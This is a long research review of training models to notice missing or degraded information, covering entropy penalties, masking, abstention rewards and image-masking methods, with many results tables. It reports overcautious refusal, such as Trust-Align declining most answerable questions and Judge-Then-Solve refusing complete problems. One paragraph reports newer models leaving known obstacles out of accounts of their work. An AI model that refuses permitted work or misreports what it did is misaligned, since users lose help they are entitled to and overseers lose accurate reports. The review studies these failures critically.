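Learned-mixin and product-of-experts lost accuracy on ordinary data in all three settings, by up to 3.8 points. Confidence regularisation lost no ordinary accuracy, although product-of-experts gained slightly more accuracy on examples where the shortcut fails. Most of the ordinary accuracy that product-of-experts lost was on examples that the weak model could solve. Adding the weak model's predictions back in restored ordinary accuracy to BERT's level but undid the gain on HANS.

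Confidence regularisation also gave the best calibration, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 5.4 on ordinary MNLI text, compared with 9.0 for BERT, 7.7 for product-of-experts and 9.9 for learned-mixin. Some of this improvement may come from training on another model's probabilities instead of hard labels, since that change alone raised accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 64.4%. The ECE comparison doesn't include a model trained on those probabilities without softening them.

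On QQP, the dataset of question pairs, the method did lower accuracy on pairs with the same meaning, from 88.4% to 85.0%, though accuracy fell further with product-of-experts (80.8%) and learned-mixin (77.5%). A weak model that uses only shared words can solve almost 80% of the QQP training pairs, and it is right with a confidence above 0.8 on 53% of all pairs, compared with 12% for MNLI. Most of the softened targets for QQP are therefore close to an even split and give the model little information about the right answer. In the formula at the start of this section, an even split lowers confidence without changing an ideal model's answers. But when data and training are limited, a model can fail to learn a very weak preference for the right label, which lowers accuracy too.

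*DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) masks the three tokens in a text that contribute most to a BERT model's score for the correct label, and adds a penalty for any difference between the outputs for the original and the masked text. One version masks every text. In a softer version, the probability of masking depends on how confidently a small model can predict the label from those three tokens.

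| Training | MNLI / HANS (%) | FEVER / rebalanced FEVER (%) | QQP / QQP-style pairs with shared words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.5 / 62.4 | 85.6 / 55.1 | 91.0 / 33.5 |
| Mask every text | 83.9 / 67.4 | 85.4 / 55.1 | 90.3 / 41.2 |
| Mask according to shortcut strength | 84.5 / 68.6 | 86.4 / 59.2 | 90.7 / 41.8 |

Masking every text lowered scores on ordinary data by 0.2 to 0.7 points. The selective version lowered them by 0.3 points on QQP and not at all on the other two datasets, and it also scored higher on all three sets where the shortcut fails.

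This penalty trains the model to give the same output with and without its most important tokens, whereas Feng and colleagues wanted the output to become less certain when important words are missing. Keeping the output the same is sensible if the token is a shortcut, but Li and colleagues give the example of a film review whose most influential word is "excellent". Their test may not separate words like this from shortcuts well. The small model predicted the labels of MNLI training texts from three tokens with 97% accuracy, far above BERT's accuracy on new texts with every word available. The tokens were chosen using the correct label, so the choice itself probably reveals the label, as it can with reduced claims.

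The penalty also ties confidence on ordinary text to confidence on damaged text. If the model has low confidence on the masked copy, it can make the two outputs agree by lowering its confidence on the original. Confidence on intact text did fall overall, most clearly on FEVER. Li and colleagues count the fall as a success, but they don't report ECE. If their BERT was as overconfident on ordinary text as such models usually are, a small fall would have improved its calibration, but a large one could have made it underconfident without changing its accuracy.

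## Does training on one kind of damage help with other kinds, or with new datasets?

Penalizing confidence on degraded inputs usually has little effect on accuracy when the test data come from the same source as the training data, but it might help on data from other sources. A model that still answers "Where did practice Super?" seems to rely on shortcuts rather than the question's meaning, and such shortcuts tend to fail on unfamiliar text. If training makes the model detect missing words, it might start using the words that justify the answer, and so perform better on new datasets.

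Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) tested this idea in *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization* and found that the penalty did not improve generalization to new datasets. They expected it to widen the gap between the model's confidence on intact and on damaged text, so that its answers would depend more on whatever the damage removed. But as with the Broncos question, a model can also widen that gap by reacting to side effects of the damage, such as shorter text or missing punctuation.

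### Four kinds of damage

Shinoda and colleagues trained the smaller versions of BERT and RoBERTa on SQuAD, using the entropy form of the penalty. They penalised confidence on one of these kinds of damage at a time, then on all four together:

- **Function-word deletion** removes words such as "the", "at" and "which" from the paragraph and the question.
- **Question deletion** leaves only the paragraph.
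- **Word shuffling** scrambles the words within each sentence but keeps the answer in one piece.
- **Sentence shuffling** changes the order of the sentences in the paragraph.

They trained each model with three random seeds and chose the penalty weight that gave the best F1 on SQuAD. Crowd workers also answered 200 examples of each kind of damage, and could leave the answer blank. The table compares the workers' F1 with the models' F1 before any penalty.

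| | Intact | Function words deleted | Question deleted | Words shuffled | Sentences shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.2 | 28.1 | 0.1 | 10.8 | 53.2 |
| BERT | 88.0 | 54.2 | 10.2 | 26.5 | 83.9 |
| RoBERTa | 91.2 | 61.0 | 11.3 | 29.3 | 87.3 |

Shinoda and colleagues read this as evidence that the models ignore features that people need, but it doesn't establish that the models' confidence was unjustified. One of their damaged questions is "NFL team represented AFC Super Bowl 50?", and most readers could answer it because the damaged paragraph still calls the Denver Broncos the AFC champion. Some workers may have left such questions blank because the text looked broken. The score of 91.2 for intact text comes from SQuAD's public leaderboard, so it doesn't show how well these workers would have done without the damage.

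Sentence shuffling is the clearest case. It leaves the question and every sentence intact, and RoBERTa loses only four points, so most of its confidence is justified. The penalty still pushes the model to give every word in the paragraph the same probability of being the answer.

### Which kinds of damage carry over to others?

Shinoda and colleagues checked whether the penalty had worked by measuring the entropy of the models' outputs. They summed the entropies for the first and last words of the answer. The models choose from at most 384 tokens, so the maximum sum is 2 × log 384 = 11.9. Each cell gives the figure for BERT, then for RoBERTa.

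| Damage penalised in training | Intact | Function words deleted | Question deleted | Words shuffled | Sentences shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 / 1.13 | 3.43 / 3.17 | 7.03 / 8.29 | 3.53 / 2.76 | 1.43 / 1.45 |
| Function-word deletion | 1.37 / 1.10 | 11.9 / 11.9 | 7.10 / 9.05 | 10.48 / 11.89 | 1.41 / 1.44 |
| Question deletion | 1.37 / 1.12 | 3.69 / 2.94 | 11.9 / 11.9 | 4.31 / 2.59 | 1.41 / 1.42 |
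| Word shuffling | 1.37 / 1.13 | 11.87 / 8.95 | 7.43 / 8.51 | 11.9 / 11.9 | 1.41 / 2.38 |
| Sentence shuffling | 1.43 / 1.09 | 3.65 / 2.27 | 7.94 / 9.08 | 3.82 / 11.9 | 1.48 / 11.9 |
| All four | 1.41 / 1.14 | 11.9 / 11.9 | 11.9 / 11.9 | 11.9 / 11.9 | 1.47 / 11.9 |

Each penalty raised the entropy to its maximum on the kind of damage used in training, except for BERT with sentence shuffling, where almost nothing changed.

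Training on one kind of damage helped with only some of the others. Training on function-word deletion helped with word shuffling, and vice versa, perhaps because both break the grammar. Training on question deletion helped with neither. A model can detect a missing question without looking closely at any word, so this training doesn't teach it to track grammar. Something similar happens with images. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) rewards a vision-language model for responding differently to an image and a masked copy of it, and reports that hiding 60% to 80% of the image worked best. Blacking out the whole image worked less well, because it encouraged the model to attend to the image regardless of what was in it.

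A model can also have high entropy and still choose the right answer. After training with all four penalties, BERT's entropy on text without function words was 11.9, but its F1 was still 31.1. The right words must often have had slightly higher probabilities than the others.

Gupta and colleagues ran a similar test with their extra "invalid" class. They trained RoBERTa to recognise one of their nine kinds of damage and tested it on all nine. These are some of the detection rates, in percent:

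| Damage used in training | Low-scoring words deleted | Words shuffled | Words reversed | Low-scoring words replaced at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring words deleted | 94.8 | 94.4 | 95.2 | 82.9 |
| Words shuffled | 32.9 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 49.5 |
| Words reversed | 17.9 | 98.6 | 99.9 | 32.7 |
| Low-scoring words replaced at random | 19.3 | 49.2 | 87.1 | 99.1 |

Training on text with deleted words also helped the model detect many other kinds of damage. A model trained on shuffled words, however, missed two thirds of the texts with deleted words, so shuffling is a poor substitute for deletion when the concern is missing words. Gupta and colleagues didn't test whether the model trained on deletions also rejected intact text from other datasets, which is the obvious risk with a detector that reacts to so many kinds of change.

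Training on several kinds of damage at once solves part of the problem. When Shinoda and colleagues applied their penalty to all four kinds of damage, RoBERTa became undecided on all four. But they didn't test a fifth kind that was left out of training, so we can't tell whether the effect would carry over to new kinds. Which kinds are used may matter as much as how many. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model was most accurate on all three kinds of character-level damage after fine-tuning on one particular kind.

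### A collapse that SQuAD didn't reveal

Shinoda and colleagues then tested the SQuAD models on five other question-answering datasets. These are RoBERTa's F1 scores on intact text:

| Damage penalised in training | SQuAD | Natural Questions | SearchQA | HotpotQA | NewsQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2 | 61.8 | 30.7 | 66.5 | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| Function-word deletion | 91.4 | 61.4 | 26.8 | 66.6 | 64.5 | 62.1 |
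| Question deletion | 91.2 | 62.0 | 31.5 | 66.2 | 64.7 | 62.8 |
| Word shuffling | 91.2 | 57.0 | 23.6 | 66.7 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Sentence shuffling | 91.3 | 17.5 | 28.6 | 66.2 | 64.7 | 61.4 |
| All four | 91.3 | 25.3 | 14.4 | 66.5 | 63.6 | 60.6 |

No penalty produced a clear gain on any dataset. With all four penalties applied together, F1 fell by 36.5 points on Natural Questions and by more than half on SearchQA. The sentence-shuffling penalty alone caused a severe drop on Natural Questions, far larger than the standard deviation between runs of about four points.

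BERT's scores changed much less than RoBERTa's. BERT lost two to three points on Natural Questions when the penalty covered function-word deletion, word shuffling or all four kinds of damage, and no other score moved by more than 0.7 points. These small changes don't show that BERT is safe from the harm seen in RoBERTa. Most of that harm came from the penalty on sentence shuffling, which failed to make BERT less confident on shuffled sentences.

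The penalties didn't help against deliberate attacks either. On two versions of SQuAD with misleading sentences added to the paragraphs, the change in F1 ranged from −1.2 to +0.1 points across both models.

A developer who checked only SQuAD would have missed this. RoBERTa's F1 there was 91.3 with all four penalties and 91.2 without them. Its confidence on intact SQuAD text also barely changed, with an entropy of 1.14 with the penalties and 1.13 without them. Choosing the penalty weight by SQuAD score can't prevent the problem, because every setting scores about the same.

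Accuracy on new datasets doesn't always collapse. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, RoBERTa was trained on MNLI with an entropy penalty on shuffled sentences. Its accuracy on SNLI rose from 88.2% to 88.8%. On ANLI, a harder dataset with three parts, it rose from 45.6% to 47.0% on the first part but fell from 27.1% to 25.8% on the second and from 26.8% to 24.3% on the third. There was no overall gain, but the drops were much smaller than the one on Natural Questions.

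### Why did RoBERTa fail on Natural Questions?

Shinoda and colleagues suggest that learning to be unsure about scrambled paragraphs doesn't help the model on real text because real datasets don't contain them. This is a reasonable explanation for the lack of improvement, but not for a loss of 44 points. If the penalised inputs were unlike anything in Natural Questions, the penalty shouldn't have changed the model's answers on that dataset.

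Another possibility is that RoBERTa treats text in the new datasets as damaged. During training, the labels on intact SQuAD paragraphs keep the model confident on them, but nothing does this for passages from other datasets. If such a passage shares some feature with the damaged inputs, on which confidence is penalised, the model may become so much less confident that its highest-scoring answer is close to arbitrary. Measuring entropy on the new datasets would test this hypothesis directly, but Shinoda and colleagues report F1 and not entropy.

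Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019), in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, describe where the texts come from, and these sources may partly explain the trouble. SearchQA passages are snippets from Google results, joined end to end. This text is choppy, so a model trained to be less confident on scrambled words might also be less confident on it. Natural Questions pairs real search queries with blocks cut from the HTML of Wikipedia pages. Sentence shuffling doesn't change the question, so the trouble with this dataset probably lies in the passages.

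However, the simplest version of the hypothesis fails. If RoBERTa had learned to be less confident on passages whose sentences don't follow on from each other, sentence shuffling should have lowered scores most on SearchQA, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, because the first two use web text and HotpotQA joins two separate Wikipedia paragraphs. Scores on the three datasets fell by 2.1, 1.3 and 0.3 points respectively. Natural Questions passages come from Wikipedia, like SQuAD's, and are about as long, averaging 153 tokens to SQuAD's 137.

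RoBERTa may therefore have learned a narrower cue, possibly spacing. In the published example of shuffled words, brackets are separated from neighboring words by spaces. RoBERTa encodes a bracket differently when a space comes before it, while BERT doesn't. If the shuffled sentences also had odd spacing, RoBERTa could have detected them without relying on order, and text extracted from HTML might trigger the same response. This would also explain why BERT couldn't tell shuffled paragraphs from ordinary ones. Shinoda and colleagues instead point to BERT's pretraining, in which it learned to judge whether one passage follows another, but that training should have made BERT more sensitive to sentence order. Repeating the experiment with normal spacing in all the texts would show whether the guess about spacing is right.

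### Masking words and keeping the label

Some training on damaged text helps with new data. MASKER, which penalises confidence when only keywords are left, improved accuracy on film reviews after training on food reviews. Other methods keep the original label on the damaged text and use no penalty.

In *Token Masking Improves Transformer-Based Text Classification*, Xu, Bowen and Taheri (2025) used a fixed probability to decide whether to replace each token with a mask symbol during training. They trained a multilingual BERT, Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and TinyLlama (1.1 billion). The main task was to identify the language of each word in mixed Spanish and English text. They then tested the models on mixed Nepali and English text, without any training on Nepali. The scores are F1 × 100.

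| Model | Spanish–English, no masking | Spanish–English, 10% masked | Nepali–English, no masking | Nepali–English, 10% masked | Nepali–English, 50% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 96.9 | 97.1 | 73.9 | 75.9 | 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.6 | 93.9 | 81.9 | 81.9 | 82.3 |
| TinyLlama | 95.0 | 95.2 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 82.6 |

Masking 10% of the tokens raised scores on the unseen language pair by about two points for two models, but not for the third. On the familiar pair, the gains were 0.4 points or less. Xu and colleagues give one score per setting, with no estimate of the variation between runs, so the smallest differences may be noise. Masking steadily lowered scores when the task was to label each word's part of speech.

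The training target probably explains some of the contrast with RoBERTa's collapse. Both methods can lead a model to treat unfamiliar text as damaged. A model trained on labeled masked text will still make its best guess from the words it can use, whereas one trained with an entropy penalty will spread its probability over every answer. The damage also differs, since hiding a tenth of the words leaves most texts readable.

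The gain is not specific to missing words either, because masking is one of many ways to stop a network from memorising its training data. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over the same 3 billion tokens. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 46.8% on six benchmarks. Hiding a random share of the input raised it to 48.0%, but a stronger penalty on large parameters raised it to 50.0%, and randomly switching off parts of the network raised it to 51.3%. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that replacing 15% of tokens with random ones worked better than masking 15%. Unlike a mask, a random token can be recognised as wrong only from its context.

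### Larger models

I know of no repeat of Shinoda and colleagues' experiment on a large language model, but there is newer work on the related question of whether a model that has learned to decline when information is missing does so sensibly in other settings.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with questions about the video game *Minecraft*. Each model received five passages from the game's wiki. Of the questions, 700 could be answered from the passages and the model's own knowledge, and the other 300 were about features added later. One model, Trust-Align 7B, was a version of Qwen2.5 trained to answer only from the passages it receives and to decline otherwise.

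| | Qwen2.5 7B | Trust-Align 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted not knowing, unanswerable questions (%) | 57.0 | 89.7 |
| Accuracy, answerable questions (%) | 57.9 | 24.5 |
| Accuracy on the answerable questions it attempted (%) | 60.5 | 57.4 |

Trust-Align could still answer questions, but it declined 401 of the 700 answerable ones, on which the original model scored 52.4%. The test is somewhat unfair to it, because the benchmark also accepts answers from a model's own knowledge. But one of the five passages contained the answer for 91% of the answerable questions, so this can't explain most of the refusals. As with RoBERTa, the training seems to have made the model treat too many unfamiliar inputs as lacking information.

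Other results suggest that transfer depends on the kind of information that is missing. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) trained small classifiers to detect, from the internal representations of six current models, whether a question lacked necessary information. These detectors transferred well between two sets of maths problems, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97, and between two sets of questions about passages, at 0.77 to 0.90. Between maths problems and SQuAD questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.38, which is worse than guessing, to 0.94. The six models weren't trained to decline, so the experiment shows only that they represent different kinds of missing information differently.

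The effect of training can disappear when only the prompt changes. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. Without that instruction at test time, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. In *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (2026), a model learned to find the table with the information needed to answer a question. It ranked the right table first 44% of the time on the benchmark used for training, but only 4% of the time on another. The 44% is probably too high, since the benchmark had no separate training set.

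Two papers report better outcomes. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) trained video models to give an answer labelled as a guess when a clip contained only clues to the answer. On videos from a source not used in training, the rate of appropriate guesses rose from 13.4% to 21.4%. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that training on maths problems with a missing premise slightly improved results on hard problems that were complete.

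## How are models that write text trained on inputs with information missing?

A film-review classifier has two labels, so it can express doubt by splitting its probability evenly between them. A language model instead writes one token at a time, spreading its probability over a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. Training it to maximise the entropy of those distributions would make it write gibberish, not "I'm not sure". Entropy also doesn't reliably measure doubt about the answer. It can be high when the model would give the same answer in many different phrasings, and low when the model correctly writes that nobody could tell.

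In an example from *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices, and the model is asked how many slices are left. The problem doesn't give the number of slices in the whole pizza. A good response might be to ask for that number, decline to answer, or give a conditional answer, such as "if the pizza had n slices, 5n/12 − 2 are left."

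Developers therefore use reinforcement learning to train models on whole responses. The model writes several responses to a prompt, another program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. How the model handles missing information after training depends on the training problems and how the program scores its responses.

### Removing a premise from a solvable problem

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, turned ordinary maths problems into 120,000 problems with a premise missing. A language model does most of the work:

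1. It splits a problem into background, conditions and question.
2. It writes a solution as a graph that shows which conditions each step depends on.
3. It picks a condition that the answer depends on, then removes or alters it.
4. It rewrites the problem so that it reads naturally. A filter discards the problem if it is still solvable.

In one original problem, Olivia answers all ten questions in a contest, gains 5 points for each correct answer, loses 2 for each wrong one, and scores 29. If c answers are correct, 5c − 2(10 − c) = 29, so c = 7. The altered version omits the point values and states only that correct answers add points and wrong ones subtract them. Nine correct answers could then also give a score of 29, if each correct answer added 4 points and each wrong one subtracted 7.

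Contrastive training for classifiers took its word scores from the model it was meant to correct. This procedure avoids that weakness by treating a condition as important if the solution uses it. The graph could still be wrong, so human experts checked 556 candidate problems. The filter's results matched theirs in 93% of cases on whether the problem had become unanswerable.

Some of the alterations are hard to defend, though. One problem defines [n] as the sum of the factors of n and asks for 11. Since [11] is 12 and [12] is 28, the answer is 28. The altered version defines [n] only for numbers below 10. Most people would apply the definition anyway and answer 28, but Tong and colleagues count this as an error. Another alteration swaps a letter in two equations, which looks like a misprint. Training on such problems may teach a model to object when a sensible person would go ahead and solve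 the problem.

### What counts as a good response?

The simplest reward in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* is this:

| | Model declines | Model answers correctly | Model answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete problem | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Premise missing | 1 | | 0 |

Suppose a model thinks a premise is missing with probability s, and that it would solve the problem with probability p if nothing is missing. Declining earns s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1 on average, and answering earns (1 − s)p. Declining therefore pays when

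s > (1 + p)/(2 + p).

The threshold is 2/3 if the model is certain it could solve the complete problem and 1/2 if it has no chance. But when a problem is clearly complete and too hard for the model, a wrong answer loses no points and declining loses one, so the model does best by guessing. This reward therefore teaches a model to look for missing premises but doesn't teach it to admit when it can't solve a problem.

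Tong and colleagues use a judge model to sort each response into one of five categories. The category determines the response's reward in training and its score in testing.

| Response to a problem with a premise missing | Reward in training | Score in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the premise | 1.0 | 100 |
| Gives a formula that contains the unknown | 0.6 | 75 |
| Declines | 0.3 | 50 |
| Answers, and states the assumption it made | −0.3 | 25 |
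| Answers, and silently invents the premise | −1.0 | 0 |

The pizza formula scores differently in the two papers. Tong and colleagues give it 0.6, but it gets nothing in the other paper, where the judge is told to count a formula with variables as an answer. The formula seems more useful than a refusal to anyone who knows the size of the pizza.

Giving asking the top reward also reflects a judgement about what users want. In training, nobody replies to the model's question, so the model doesn't learn to use the reply. Asking is little use when the text came from a scanned archive or an automated process with nobody to respond.

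### Noticing a gap and acting on it

A model can notice that a premise is missing and answer anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* measured how often this happens by having a judge model read the reasoning that two models wrote before their answers. It then compared three remedies: an instruction in the prompt to check for missing information, reinforcement learning with the simple reward above, and a more structured method called Judge-Then-Solve.

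In Judge-Then-Solve, the model first lists the information it has and the information it would need, then writes "answerable" or "unanswerable". If it writes "unanswerable", it has to stop reasoning and decline. It gets extra reward for keeping to this format and for a final response that matches its verdict. Only when the model fails, a length bonus or penalty of up to 0.1 favours shorter responses if it should have declined and longer ones if the problem was complete.

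All figures are percentages. "Noticed" and "declined" refer to problems with information missing, and "correct" refers to complete problems.

| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B: noticed | Declined | Correct | Qwen3 30B: noticed | Declined | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 45.3 | 18.6 | 91.8 | 52.9 | 21.1 | 97.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 56.5 | 52.7 | 89.1 | 72.8 | 65.8 | 94.0 |
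| Simple reward | 64.7 | 52.7 | 90.3 | 69.4 | 63.6 | 96.1 |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 | 88.5 | 86.8 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 93.4 |

Without a remedy, both models noticed missing information more than twice as often as they declined to answer. The simple reward narrowed this difference, but the size of the change is uncertain for Qwen because the paper gives its detection rate as 69.4% in one place and 77.8% in another. An instruction in the prompt made the models decline about as often as the simple reward did, but reinforcement learning lowered scores on complete problems less, by about 1.5 points compared with 2.7 and 3.5.

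After Judge-Then-Solve training, the models declined to answer almost every time they noticed a gap. The format largely guarantees this, since a model that has written "unanswerable" must stop, so the share of gaps noticed is a more informative measure. DeepSeek noticed far more gaps, but Qwen noticed 72.9%, almost exactly the same share as with an instruction alone.

The structured method also reduced performance on complete problems the most. DeepSeek declined 7.6% of them and Qwen 5.3%. Both models were slightly more accurate than before on the complete problems they attempted, at about 94% and 99%, so the loss comes from needless refusals.

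Training with Judge-Then-Solve raised the average entropy per token on problems with a missing premise from 0.36 to 0.63, although the reward doesn't include entropy. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model stays uncertain about the missing premise, and the high values cluster around words related to it. But responses also shrank from more than 2,600 tokens to about 350. If the text cut was mostly routine calculation, whose tokens are easy to predict, the average would rise even if the model's uncertainty about the premise stayed the same.

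Newer models can also fail to report a gap. According to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work.

### What happens on complete problems?

After training with the simple reward, the models scored slightly higher on complete problems. On Omni-Math, a set of olympiad-level problems, Qwen3's pass@8, the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts, rose from 86.44% to 86.89%. DeepSeek's rose from 76.67% to 77.78%. With 450 problems, that is two more for Qwen3 and five more for DeepSeek, which could easily be luck. Pass@8 can also hide needless refusals, because a model that declines seven times and solves the problem once still passes. These results are evidence that the training did no serious harm, but not that it helped.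 The clearer change was that Qwen3's responses shrank from 44,000 tokens to 34,800, and a judge model counted 40% fewer unproductive hesitations in its reasoning.

Tong and colleagues measured accuracy without this allowance for repeated attempts. They compared three kinds of reinforcement learning: training on complete problems only, training with a reward for writing "I don't know" when a premise is missing, and training with their five-level reward. About 30% of the problems used with the five-level reward had a premise missing. The table shows the score for handling missing premises, then accuracy on complete problems from primary-school level (GSM8K) to competition level (AIME).

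| Model | Training | Missing premises (0–100) | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Complete problems only | 8.7 | 93.9 | 93.4 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | "I don't know" | 48.7 | 88.0 | 92.4 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | Five-level reward | 51.7 | 91.5 | 92.6 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | Complete problems only | 5.3 | 94.8 | 93.6 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | "I don't know" | 49.4 | 89.7 | 91.2 | 67.3 |
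| Qwen3 14B | Five-level reward | 57.2 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 69.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Complete problems only | 6.2 | 84.2 | 43.2 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | "I don't know" | 51.3 | 83.3 | 39.0 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Five-level reward | 53.6 | 81.4 | 41.6 | 4.2 |

The five-level reward lowered accuracy most on GSM8K, by 2.4 to 4.2 points, although its problems are the easiest. This is possibly because word problems about shopping and sharing leave a lot unsaid, so a model trained to look for gaps finds some that don't matter. The changes on AIME are too small to interpret. For the smaller Qwen model, the drop is one answer in 240.

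A model that always declined to answer would score 50 for missing premises, so the smaller Qwen model's 51.7 is little better than constant refusal. The larger model scored 57.2, so some of its responses must have been questions or formulas. The comparison also favours the five-level reward because the test uses the same scale as the training. A model trained to write "I don't know" can hardly score above 50, however well it recognises that a premise is missing.

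The model that scored 8.7 after training on complete problems could apparently detect many missing premises, but it seldom declined to answer unless the prompt gave it that option. On UMWP, a set of unanswerable maths problems from other researchers, it scored 8.8. Every acceptable response earns at least 50, so at most 18% of its responses were acceptable. When Tong and colleagues added a line telling the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know, it declined 74% of the time. These figures don't show how many complete problems it would also have declined with that line in the prompt.

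Training on a larger share of problems with missing premises lowers accuracy on complete math problems. Tong and colleagues varied this share in short training runs on 10,000 problems. As it rose from 10% to 30% to 50%, the score for missing premises rose from 28 to 44 to 53, while accuracy fell from 92.5% to 90.1% to 82.1% on GSM8K and from 63.3% to 60.8% to 52.6% on AIME. The standard mixture did little harm on other complete tasks. The average on LiveBench, a broad benchmark, stayed at 59.0, and the score on university science problems fell from 56.0 to 53.7.

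### Hiding part of an image

Vision-language models can ignore a picture and answer from the wording of the question. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* introduces PAPO, a method that trains them to depend on the picture. Its developers first examined 200 wrong answers from a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and found that 67% came from misreading the image, such as attaching a label to the wrong side of a triangle.

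In PAPO, the model sees the full image and writes a response. The program then hides 60% of the image's patches and computes how probable the same response would be with the masked image. Training maximises the usual reward for correct answers plus these terms:

γ KL(p_full ‖ p_masked) − η₁ H(p_full) − η₂ H(p_masked).

Here p_full and p_masked are the model's outputs with the full and the masked image. The KL term is large when hiding the image makes the response much less probable, which suggests that the model used the image. This term has no upper limit, so training can collapse if γ is too high. The developers saw entropy rise during such a collapse, so they added the last two terms to limit it. The final term makes the model *more* certain on the degraded input, which is the opposite of what the classifier penalty does.

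PAPO raised average accuracy on intact images from 47.9% to 49.9% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 58.8% to 61.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Most of the larger model's gain comes from one counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. The paper's biggest improvement, from 55.0% to 63.2%, is hard to interpret because the ordinary training run used for comparison collapsed.

Hiding random patches of the image gave better results than hiding the patches that stand out, as picked by another vision model, DINOv2. The developers think this is because masking the salient regions hides whole objects, so the model can make its two outputs differ by attending to every object, without finding the parts that matter. They didn't test this explanation. Another possible reason is that DINOv2 picks patches without taking the question as input. In a geometry problem, the answer may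 depend on a small number beside a line, which doesn't stand out.

Black images have a related weakness, since the model can recognise one without examining any details. The smaller model averaged 48.5% accuracy after training with black images and 48.9% after training with 80% of the patches hidden. The difference is small, but training with black images also collapsed sooner.

### Adding images that keep the information

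PAPO rewards a model for reacting to a change in the image, even if the change is irrelevant. In *CPPO*, Rezaei, Gholami and colleagues (2026) address this by adding a third image that looks different but keeps the information. They make it by shifting the colours of the original, blurring it, or tilting it slightly. They make the degraded image by hiding 80% of the patches or cropping away 70% of the picture. To check both kinds of change, they tested an untrained model on the original and altered images. Its average accuracy was 42.1% on the originals, about 41% on the versions that keep the information, and 26% to 27% on those that remove it.

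Let KL₊ be the divergence between the model's outputs on the original and on the version that keeps the information, and KL₋ the divergence between its outputs on the original and the degraded version. The loss simplifies to

L = log(1 + exp((KL₊ − KL₋)/τ)),

where τ is a constant. The loss falls when the model reacts strongly to lost information and weakly to a change of colour or angle. Once KL₋ is much larger than KL₊, the loss is close to zero and there is little left to gain, whereas PAPO keeps rewarding a larger divergence.

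Rezaei and colleagues also apply the loss more selectively, using only the half of the tokens whose entropy rises most on the degraded image. In a response to a geometry problem, for example, "the base is 10 cm" comes from the image, but the steps for solving an equation don't. They also apply the loss only to responses that earn an above-average reward, because training on the others could strengthen the link between an image and a misreading of it.

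If the model makes up a number and stays certain of it when the image is removed, the entropy doesn't rise, so this selection may leave the token most in need of correction out of the loss. The gradient had the same weakness when it ranked "Broncos" as the least important word.

With the same training data and number of steps, the average accuracies on seven tests were:

| Training | 3 billion parameters (%) | 7 billion parameters (%) |
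|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 37.8 | 46.7 |
| PAPO | 38.1 | 46.8 |
| CPPO | 40.0 | 48.2 |

PAPO's advantage over ordinary training nearly disappears here, perhaps because these tests don't include the counting test. CPPO takes 39% more time than ordinary training, but the extra time doesn't explain its gain. On four of the tests, the smaller model averaged 40.5% with CPPO and 39.5% after twice the usual amount of ordinary training. The gain also depends on which tokens the new loss covers. In a smaller experiment, accuracy was 34.7% with ordinary training, 36.2% when the loss covered every token, and 38.6% when it covered half of them.

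In *Not All Tokens See Equally*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) use the divergence to weight tokens rather than maximising it. For each token, they compare the model's outputs with and without the image. Tokens whose probability depends heavily on the image get a larger share of the reward or penalty for the whole response. The researchers report higher accuracy than with PAPO. Their method gives the model no direct incentive to change its answer when the image is missing, so it can't push the model into a different wrong answer.

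### A different answer is not calibrated doubt

Suppose a question has three equally common answers, and a model that sees the full image gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. If a mask then hides everything relevant, a calibrated model would give each answer a probability of one third. The table compares this calibrated output with two confident wrong ones. The CPPO results use assumed values of τ = 1 and KL₊ = 0.1.

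| Output on the masked image | Entropy (classifier penalty: higher is better) | KL from the full-image output (PAPO: higher is better) | CPPO loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 1.10 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | 0.39 | 2.46 | 0.09 |
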